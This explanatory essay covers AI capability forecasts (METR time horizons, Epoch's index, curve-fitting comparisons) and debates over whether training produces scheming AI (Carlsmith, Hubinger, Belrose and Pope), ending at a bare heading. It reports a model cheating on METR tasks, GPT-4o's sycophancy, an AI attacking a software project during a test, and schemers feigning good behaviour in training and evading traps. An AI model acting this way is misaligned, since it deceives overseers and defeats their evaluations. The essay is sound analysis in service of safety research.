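Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *β* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. Systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than *h*. A system with a ten-hour horizon would complete about 80% of two-hour tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

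GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks, which raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March METR (2026) noted that correcting one mistake in its analysis had cut the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

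By then the best systems were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the system cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

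METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each AI system's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. It fits a statistical model to all the scores, estimating each system's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that systems that took different tests can be compared. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

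On 11 November 2026, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

Progress since late 2024 looks linear on the index and exponential when the horizon is measured in hours. Both descriptions can be right, because if the index rises by 14 points a year while the horizon doubles three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points. Someone who calls steady growth the simple view and explosive growth an extravagant one may therefore be describing the same record on two scales.

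Even the scale in hours is less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A more flexible curve was more accurate on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. That curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so it was much easier for AI to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line.

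### Comparisons of the candidate curves

Most forecasters use one of four kinds of curve:

- Steady exponential: the horizon doubles at fixed intervals.
- Faster than exponential: each doubling takes less time than the last.
- Change of slope: growth is exponential before and after some date, but at different rates.
- S-curve: growth starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of systems released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

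Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions against the next six months of data, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. This method penalises needless complexity without a formula, because a curve that bends to fit noise will predict badly.

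On three of the four measures, a pair of lines did best, one for ordinary systems and one for reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning systems was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line did best. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each of the first three measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison is evidence of a speed-up but doesn't test whether progress will level off.

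Other analysts also see a speed-up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had apparently not begun by November 2026.

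*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues for the S-curve. Its S-curve, fitted to 15 leading systems in METR's data, had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. With 15 data points, a gap that large would easily outweigh Akaike's penalty for one extra parameter.

But they admit that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A 20-minute error for a system with a two-hour horizon is small on a logarithmic scale, but on the ordinary scale it matters far more than any plausible error in GPT-2's two-second horizon, so the last few systems largely determine which curve fits better.

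Later results also count against this S-curve. Its growth starts to slow on 6 June 2025, the point at which an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. METR estimated horizons of about one and a half to two and a half hours for leading systems around that date, which implies a ceiling of three to five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, all of which is above that ceiling.

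A second model from Ge and colleagues multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. In that model, reasoning starts to level off in June 2026 unless there is a new breakthrough. The researchers offered both models as plausible alternatives rather than forecasts.

### An extra parameter that doesn't pay

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the 13 reasoning systems that had set a record on the index, from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). The best-fit straight line through these scores rises by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for the non-reasoning systems before them.

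A parabola, which lets the growth speed up, fits better. But if the errors follow a bell curve, Akaike's score is *n* log *S* + 2*k* plus a constant, where *n* is the number of points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters.

| Curve | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 14.71 | 38.9 |
| Parabola | 3 | 13.24 | 39.6 |

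The parabola makes the data only about twice as probable as the line does. Akaike's criterion requires a factor of 2.7, so the line has a slightly lower, and therefore better, score.

Adding Fable 5.2's November score of 174 reverses the result, and the parabola wins by 8.6. This is only a rough check, since it leaves out the records set between June and November, and published scores can differ by a few points. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, not the 169 in the newsletter. But the parabola would still win by 4 if Fable 5.2 had scored 171. With so few data points, a preference for the simpler curve can stop being right between September and November.

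### How quickly the forecasts diverge

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and had been doubling every 3.6 months. The four kinds of curve could all fit that, and they could continue like this:

| Curve | November 2027 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 41,000 hours |
| Slope changes to a doubling every 7 months | 130 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 580 hours | infinite |
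| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 300 hours | 980 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is about four times the lowest, which is not much more than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. After three years, the steady exponential gives about 20 years of full-time work, while the S-curve gives about six months. The infinite horizon is a meaningful result because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a system able to do every task an expert can, however long, would have one. If anyone ever built such a system, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially to get there.

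The line and the parabola fitted to Epoch's 13 data points diverge in the same way. They differ by less than 2 points in November 2026, by 7 at the end of 2027 and by 38 at the end of 2030. The 2030 gap is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A penalty for complexity cannot settle disagreements this far from the data, because using one assumes that the process behind the data stays the same. Epoch's test scored curves on how well they predicted the next six months, so it gives a reason to trust the winning curve for about that long. Over five years, the process could change because companies run short of computing power or AI takes over much of the research.

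Over long periods, errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a system with o1's 39-minute horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away from tasks that take a person a month. If the true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by only 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

### "The line continues"

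The exponential trend has lasted since 2019, through several changes in how companies train AI. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not put an upper limit on the system's abilities but thought the results fitted a "roughly on-trend" advance. Extending the trend line would have predicted progress better than assuming that it was about to stop.

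A straight-line extrapolation depends on where the data starts. METR's analysis of January 2026 gives three lines, one each for data since 2019, 2023 and 2024. If we start from METR's revised figure of 121 minutes for o3 and extend each doubling time to 20 November 2026, we get horizons of about 16, 44 and 189 hours. The reported figure was about 40 hours, so the line from 2023 did best. This is a rough test, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime. But all three lines have two parameters, so nobody could have chosen between them by counting parameters. The starting date is an additional choice that the usual formula doesn't penalize.

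Extrapolation failed more clearly on the index. Extending the line for ordinary systems to June 2026 gives about 144, but the actual record was 162.5 because companies found a new way to train AI.

The new line has held up well since that break, though progress has lately been faster than it predicts. Epoch's September trend predicted a score of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. If that trend still held, a given record-setting system had about a 5% chance of scoring that high. But several systems have had that chance since June, so one high score is weaker evidence of another acceleration than the 5% suggests.

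### "Growth always levels off"

AI progress will probably follow an S-curve in the long run, because nothing can keep doubling forever in a finite world. But we can't infer from this when growth will level off. An S-curve also has one more parameter than an exponential, the height of the ceiling, so people who call it the simple view are relying on a reference class of past technologies rather than a count of parameters.

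Early data barely constrain the ceiling of an S-curve. An S-curve that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the matching exponential, and the two percentages stay equal as it rises. A 5% gap would be hard to detect, because METR's estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the horizon were doubling every 3.6 months, it would take only about 15 months to get from 5% of the ceiling to half of it. So the absence of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. METR notes that tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, which is why it doesn't fit an S-curve.

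Some measures of AI progress have to level off because they have a maximum score. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and records how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score therefore doubled about four times in 13 months. At that pace it would pass 100% around March 2027, so the curve must flatten soon even if AI keeps improving as fast as ever.

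### From test scores to real work and to doom

METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems also had to design new evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six systems tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

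In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work were improving as fast as the test scores, a gap of that size would delay a given ability by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam says the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

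Even a perfect forecast of AI capability would not show whether the outcome is good or bad. A system could get the same capability score whether it served its operators faithfully or worked against them. Suppose the latest results raise someone's credence that AI will surpass people at everything by 2035 from 40% to 80%. Their credence in doom by this route rises from 2% to 4% if they give doom a 5% chance once such AI exists, and from 24% to 48% if they give it a 60% chance. Faster progress might also raise that chance by leaving less time for safety research, or lower it by giving safety researchers better tools, and the capability curves don't show which effect is larger.

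## Simplicity as a claim about what AI training produces

Whether a capable system serves its operators or works against them depends largely on what its training produced. A training process has a simplicity bias if it tends to find the simple solutions among all those that would do well in training. Whether a process has this bias is a factual question, while Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, so someone who rejects the razor can still accept that training favors simple solutions.

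People often confuse the two meanings. The hypothesis that an AI will do what its makers trained it to do may be simpler because it posits no hidden motives, but that doesn't mean obedience takes a shorter program than disobedience. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns of a third usage, "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". Calling a goal simple in this sense only repeats the claim that training will probably produce it.

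### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, yet they usually do well on new cases. Sterkenburg says the classical theory does not explain this success.

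Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this puzzle on a very small problem. Their networks received seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a rule is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible rules. The researchers scored each rule's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a string compresses. They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded the resulting rules. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the rule's complexity.

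The bias has to be this strong because the number of rules with complexity *K* grows as about 2^*K*. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of rules and halves the probability of each, every level of complexity has roughly the same total probability.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakened one when the target rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 rules that fit the training data did no better than chance. The weakened network still made the simplest rules about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, yet it overfitted, fitting the examples without learning the pattern behind them.

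Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs behaved similarly. But Mingard and colleagues thought that much of the success of systems like GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

Some researchers have since asked where the bias comes from. According to the "volume hypothesis", rules that generalise well take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much of that space behaves like a given network. The volume shrank as a language model trained, as one would expect if the model was becoming more complex. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with a random choice among networks that fit the training images. The advantage of gradient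 descent generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. With enough data, the design of the network may therefore matter more than the path training takes, though their largest network had only about 150,000 weights.

The bias toward simplicity can also impair learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites research in which transformers, the networks behind language models, favour simple rules so strongly that they fail to learn from some noisy data sets.

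### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule, and then pays again for each example that the rule predicts imperfectly:

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

Here *L* is the length of the rule in bits, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the average number of bits the rule wastes per example.

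Suppose a program has to tell water birds from land birds. The rule "look for water in the background" might take 100 bits to describe and waste 0.5 bits per picture, while "look at the bird" takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per picture. The background rule uses fewer bits in total up to 2,250 pictures, after which the bird rule uses fewer. A third rule, which also works out where each picture was taken, might take 5,000 bits and waste none. It would use the fewest bits beyond 40,000 pictures, but a program that learned it could fail on pictures from a new place.

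Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The networks switched from one kind of rule to another as the theory predicted. So a simplicity bias can lead to the intended rule or to a bad one, depending on which other rules are available and how much data there is.

### The counting argument

Arguments for doom that rely on this kind of bias are mostly about scheming. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with an AI that gets a reward for collecting gold coins:

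1. To do well, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training now will help it get that later.
3. So there are more schemers that do well in training than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

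The second premise assumes that scheming works. For that to be true, behaving well must prevent training from changing the AI's goal, and the AI must have a good enough chance of gaining power afterwards. Carlsmith isn't sure of either.

The step from 3 to 4 is harder to defend, because it treats every individual goal as equally likely. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 83% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. If Bob loves Mexican food, both figures are probably too high.

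Training is also very selective. Suppose that schemers' goals outnumbered other goals by 2^100 to 1, a ratio Carlsmith made up. If each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith therefore relies on what he calls a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He estimated a 25% chance of scheming if developers used the standard methods of 2023 to train a goal-directed AI that was somewhat better than humans and understood its own situation. This isn't an estimate of P(doom), because a schemer might fail or people might catch it.

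### Whether a schemer's goal is simpler

Evan Hubinger argued in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), that scheming is the default result of machine learning. In one of his arguments, he divides an AI into a model of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. Any very capable AI needs roughly the same first two parts, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. An AI that shares its developers' aims must contain a full description of them. An AI that defers to its developers needs a precise way to identify what it should defer to. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, so its advantage grows as the developers' aims get more complicated.

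More training data would not remove this advantage. In Marty and colleagues' formula, data can overcome a preference for a short rule only if the longer rule wastes fewer bits. But a perfect schemer behaves exactly like an honest system in training, so *D* is the same for both, and the formula can distinguish them only by *L*.

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the difference is tiny. Any capable AI already needs a concept of honesty to understand people, so an honest AI's goal only has to point to that concept. If the AI has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer needs 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, a schemer's simpler goal frees up at most about 50 weights out of a trillion. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer must do to work out why good behaviour serves its goals and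 when to stop behaving well.

Whether 50 bits is a small gap depends on how the simplicity bias works. If simplicity helps only because it frees weights for other uses, 50 weights hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, 50 bits make the simpler goal about a quadrillion times as likely. Hubinger says a gap of 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured the gap.

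Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, an AI trained to get gold coins could end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, just because "hydrogen" was the easiest concept to point to. Most people who worry about schemers expect a schemer's goals to be more closely related to its training.

Hubinger considers whether training could discourage scheming by favouring fast programs, since schemers have to do extra reasoning. He doubts that developers would train networks this way, because he thinks real-world data are mostly simple, so networks biased towards simplicity will perform better. As evidence, he cites translation models in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. Here the razor is a claim about nature, and it supports a prediction about which methods developers will choose. It doesn't support a prediction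 about goals in the same way. As Carlsmith notes, a simple theory of physics may be more likely to be true, but there is no true goal for a network to discover.

Hubinger has another argument that doesn't depend on counting or simplicity. A half-trained AI may have crude goals, such as getting things that look like gold coins. Once the AI understands its training, gradient descent could quickly improve its performance by making those goals long-term, since the AI would then have a reason to do whatever its trainers wanted. If the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes, this argument could be right even if the counting argument is wrong.

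### The complexity of human values

Another argument applies to misaligned AI in general. Human values have many details that don't follow from one another, and getting even one wrong could spoil the result. Training data don't settle every detail, so training will probably produce an AI whose values are wrong in some way that matters.

Harms summarises the first two premises as "value is complex and fragile" and explains the third as a kind of overfitting. Human feedback contains information about what people want, but also noise and bias, and a network learns all of it. Harms writes that an AI trained on slaveholders' approval would learn to argue for slavery.

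In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for inevitable doom to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate the chance that a protein would assemble itself at random and conclude that evolution is impossible. They ignore that evolution keeps and modifies what already works. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar. Gyges quotes Yudkowsky on the 2^1,000,000 minds that a million bits could describe, and answers that nobody picks an AI at random from that set. Developers start from existing systems and train new ones mostly on data that people produced.

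This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the size of the space alone. But Harms's argument requires only that feedback differs systematically from what is good for people. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct this difference, and could make the AI better at telling people what they want to hear.

The complexity of human values also matters less if the AI has already learned them. A system that predicts human writing has to represent a great deal about what people care about, so training has to make the system act on the right part of that knowledge rather than build it from nothing. "What is good for people", "what people ask for" and "what people will approve of" usually recommend the same action, so a system aimed at the wrong one of these could go unnoticed for a long time. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling, which takes the first thing it sees to be its mother and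 is usually right, but is wrong if a human hatched the egg.

### Belrose and Pope's reply

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the counting argument would also wrongly predict that training nearly always produces networks that overfit. More networks overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises has to follow a fairly specific rule, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.

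In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong, but the network still generalised. Larger networks can represent more of these bad functions, yet they usually generalise better than small ones.

Ordinary training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks scored nearly perfectly on the training data but close to chance on everything else, and their weights were often close to those of a good network. Ordinary training still found a solution that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

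Belrose and Pope argue that the case for expecting scheming wrongly relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would give every event a 50% chance. Without this principle, they see very little reason to expect scheming, and they suggest a credence of "perhaps 0.1% or less" that it will arise spontaneously.

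### What one should count

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument, which counts ways of building a network instead of functions. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion imagined a network with one megabyte of memory, or eight million bits. A table of the training examples might fill half of it, leaving four million bits free to take any value. A simple rule might fill only 8,000 bits, leaving 7,992,000 free. Networks that use the rule would then outnumber those that use the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000, so a count of networks correctly predicts that training will find the rule.

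The possible counts lead to very different predictions:

| What gets equal weight | Prediction about new examples | Prediction about scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Every function that fits the training data | Networks fail | Almost none is competent enough to scheme |
| Every setting of the weights that fits | Networks generalise if a simple rule fits | Depends on how many settings produce each goal, which nobody knows |
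| Every possible long-term goal | None | Schemers are the great majority |
| Every type of AI: honest, reward-seeking or scheming | None | One in three is a schemer |

Mingard and colleagues' results are evidence for the second row, at least in small networks, but that row has no known answer about scheming. One commenter tried to supply one by arguing that "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", so random contents would usually fill the blank. This assumes that networks have a separate slot for a goal. Belrose and Pope think they don't, because it would be wasteful to keep a general planning system that could serve any goal. In their view, saying that an AI has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour.

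Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. A network that has overfitted fails on new examples, so a test will reveal it, but a schemer would pass the same test on purpose. Good generalisation is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

A sceptical commenter replied by citing an experiment in which an AI had to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to look for it, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the data. This is encouraging, but the AI couldn't have understood its training well enough to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a system that can.

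Belrose and Pope's reply considerably weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 0.1%. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% requires a likelihood ratio of 333 against scheming. Both sides expect trained networks to generalise, so the fact that they do is far too weak as evidence to produce that ratio. Rejecting the principle of indifference also removes only one reason for a high estimate, without giving a reason for a very low one.

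Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence about the bias of training. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that nobody can stop it. Belrose and Pope also argue that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks they consider effectively shallow. That second argument is weaker now that leading systems reason at length before answering. On the other side, a defender of Hubinger's style of reasoning conceded in the same discussion that there is no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely.

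### What training has produced so far

Recent research on "emergent misalignment" gives some evidence about how training affects an AI's character. Researchers train a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites several studies of the effect. One of them, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* by Anna Soligo and colleagues, states its finding in its title. A 2025 study by Arush Tagade and colleagues reports that strengthening a model's sense of identity reduces the effect and can reverse it.

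These results fit the idea that training favours a compact change, such as "behave like a bad character", over a rule with many exceptions. The idea that an AI's goal is drawn at random from everything it could want doesn't fit them. The implications for safety are mixed, because a few bad examples could spoil an AI's character in general, but the effects of good examples might spread just as widely. The results don't test the main premise about schemers, since these models misbehave openly.

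Harms gives the example of GPT-4o, which became sycophantic as a direct result of training on human approval. This supports the claim that AI learns the flaws in its feedback, and it is also what one would expect from an AI that seeks approval instead of power. Openly harmful conduct is harder to interpret. In July 2026, an AI attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test, but the attack alone isn't enough to tell whether the AI had a long-term goal or was just pursuing its task too aggressively.

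Hubinger's theory includes a testable prediction that some early schemers will be caught by traps, in which an AI wrongly believes it can safely misbehave. If many well-designed traps catch none, that is evidence against scheming in the systems tested. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because Hubinger also expects more capable schemers to recognise the traps.

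## Whether an unprecedented event can be given a probability

Nobody has measured how often superhuman AI systems scheme, so Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% are both judgements, as is every figure for P(doom). Some people think such judgements shouldn't be given a number at all, or at least that governments should ignore the number.

### The reliability objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to do this when the subject is AI, because most of the probabilities people encounter have a sound method behind them.

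Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for extinction by AI. The first is to use past frequencies, but they think extinction by AI has no useful reference class. The second is to calculate the risk from a tested theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones should happen, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

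A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that they can predict doom. Someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting doom, and a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is very hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million scored forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%.

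They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they think such forecasts may help companies. But they conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that people can reasonably reject a forecaster's hunch as one.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same objection more bluntly, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk also reports Hubinger's ten-year figure as a forecast for 2030. If the risk is the same each year, this shorter period more than doubles the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's figure.

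Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, argues that even an accurate probability can leave out what planners need to know. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form that power would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have prepared them for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't learn from a P(doom) of 10% which safeguard is likely to fail. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

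These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement, but governments still need some idea of how likely doom is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also be helpful if the risk is high. A government that adopts only the measures that would be worth having at zero risk will make the same choices as one that is sure the risk is zero.

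Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers when they want to be exact. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

Another reader pointed out that P(doom) combines a danger with people's response to it. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of extinction by asteroid near zero, but this would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. The reader thought this made probabilities useless for AI, because nobody can say what development without any safety work would look like. Conditional probabilities help here. If someone gives doom a 12% chance without a particular law and a 9% chance with it, a legislator can use the difference.

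### Credence as a summary of evidence

The usual reply to the sceptics is that every P(doom) is a subjective probability, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains. It describes how strongly a person believes something given the evidence, and doesn't measure a property of the world.

People have degrees of belief whether or not they put numbers on them. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 or to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second is far less likely than the first. One could invent more phrases to mark such differences, but percentages mark them better.

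The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected degrees of belief, or credences, to choices. On their account, someone has a 60% credence in a claim if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. People whose prices break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a 60% credence that superintelligence will exist by 2040 and a 55% credence that it won't. They would pay $60 for a ticket on the first claim and $55 for a ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they will have spent $115 to get $100.

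Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, but ordinary decisions can also indicate how likely people think an event is. Suppose a $50 billion programme would prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. An official who rejects the programme because its expected benefit is too small must think the disaster less than 0.5% likely, even if they refuse to give a number. This inference requires knowing the official's reasons, since an official might instead doubt that the programme would work.

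The betting argument supports coherence, which means that a person's credences have to fit together. A coherent person can't think extinction by AI more likely than doom, or doom by 2030 more likely than doom by 2050. But Soares's 90% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% could both belong to coherent sets of beliefs, and so could an 80% chance of aliens within ten years. Coherence doesn't make any of these numbers accurate. Forecasters need good evidence for that, and the sceptics are right to ask for it.

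A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and a process whose outcomes have been arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The credence in heads is 50% in all three cases. This doesn't bother Alexander, because anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask.

The difference also appears when new evidence comes in. By Laplace's rule, someone who has never seen a coin tossed should raise their probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67% after seeing one head, while someone who has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses should raise it only to 50.5%. Two people with a P(doom) of 10% may likewise differ in how much the same news would change their estimates.

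### Intervals of probability

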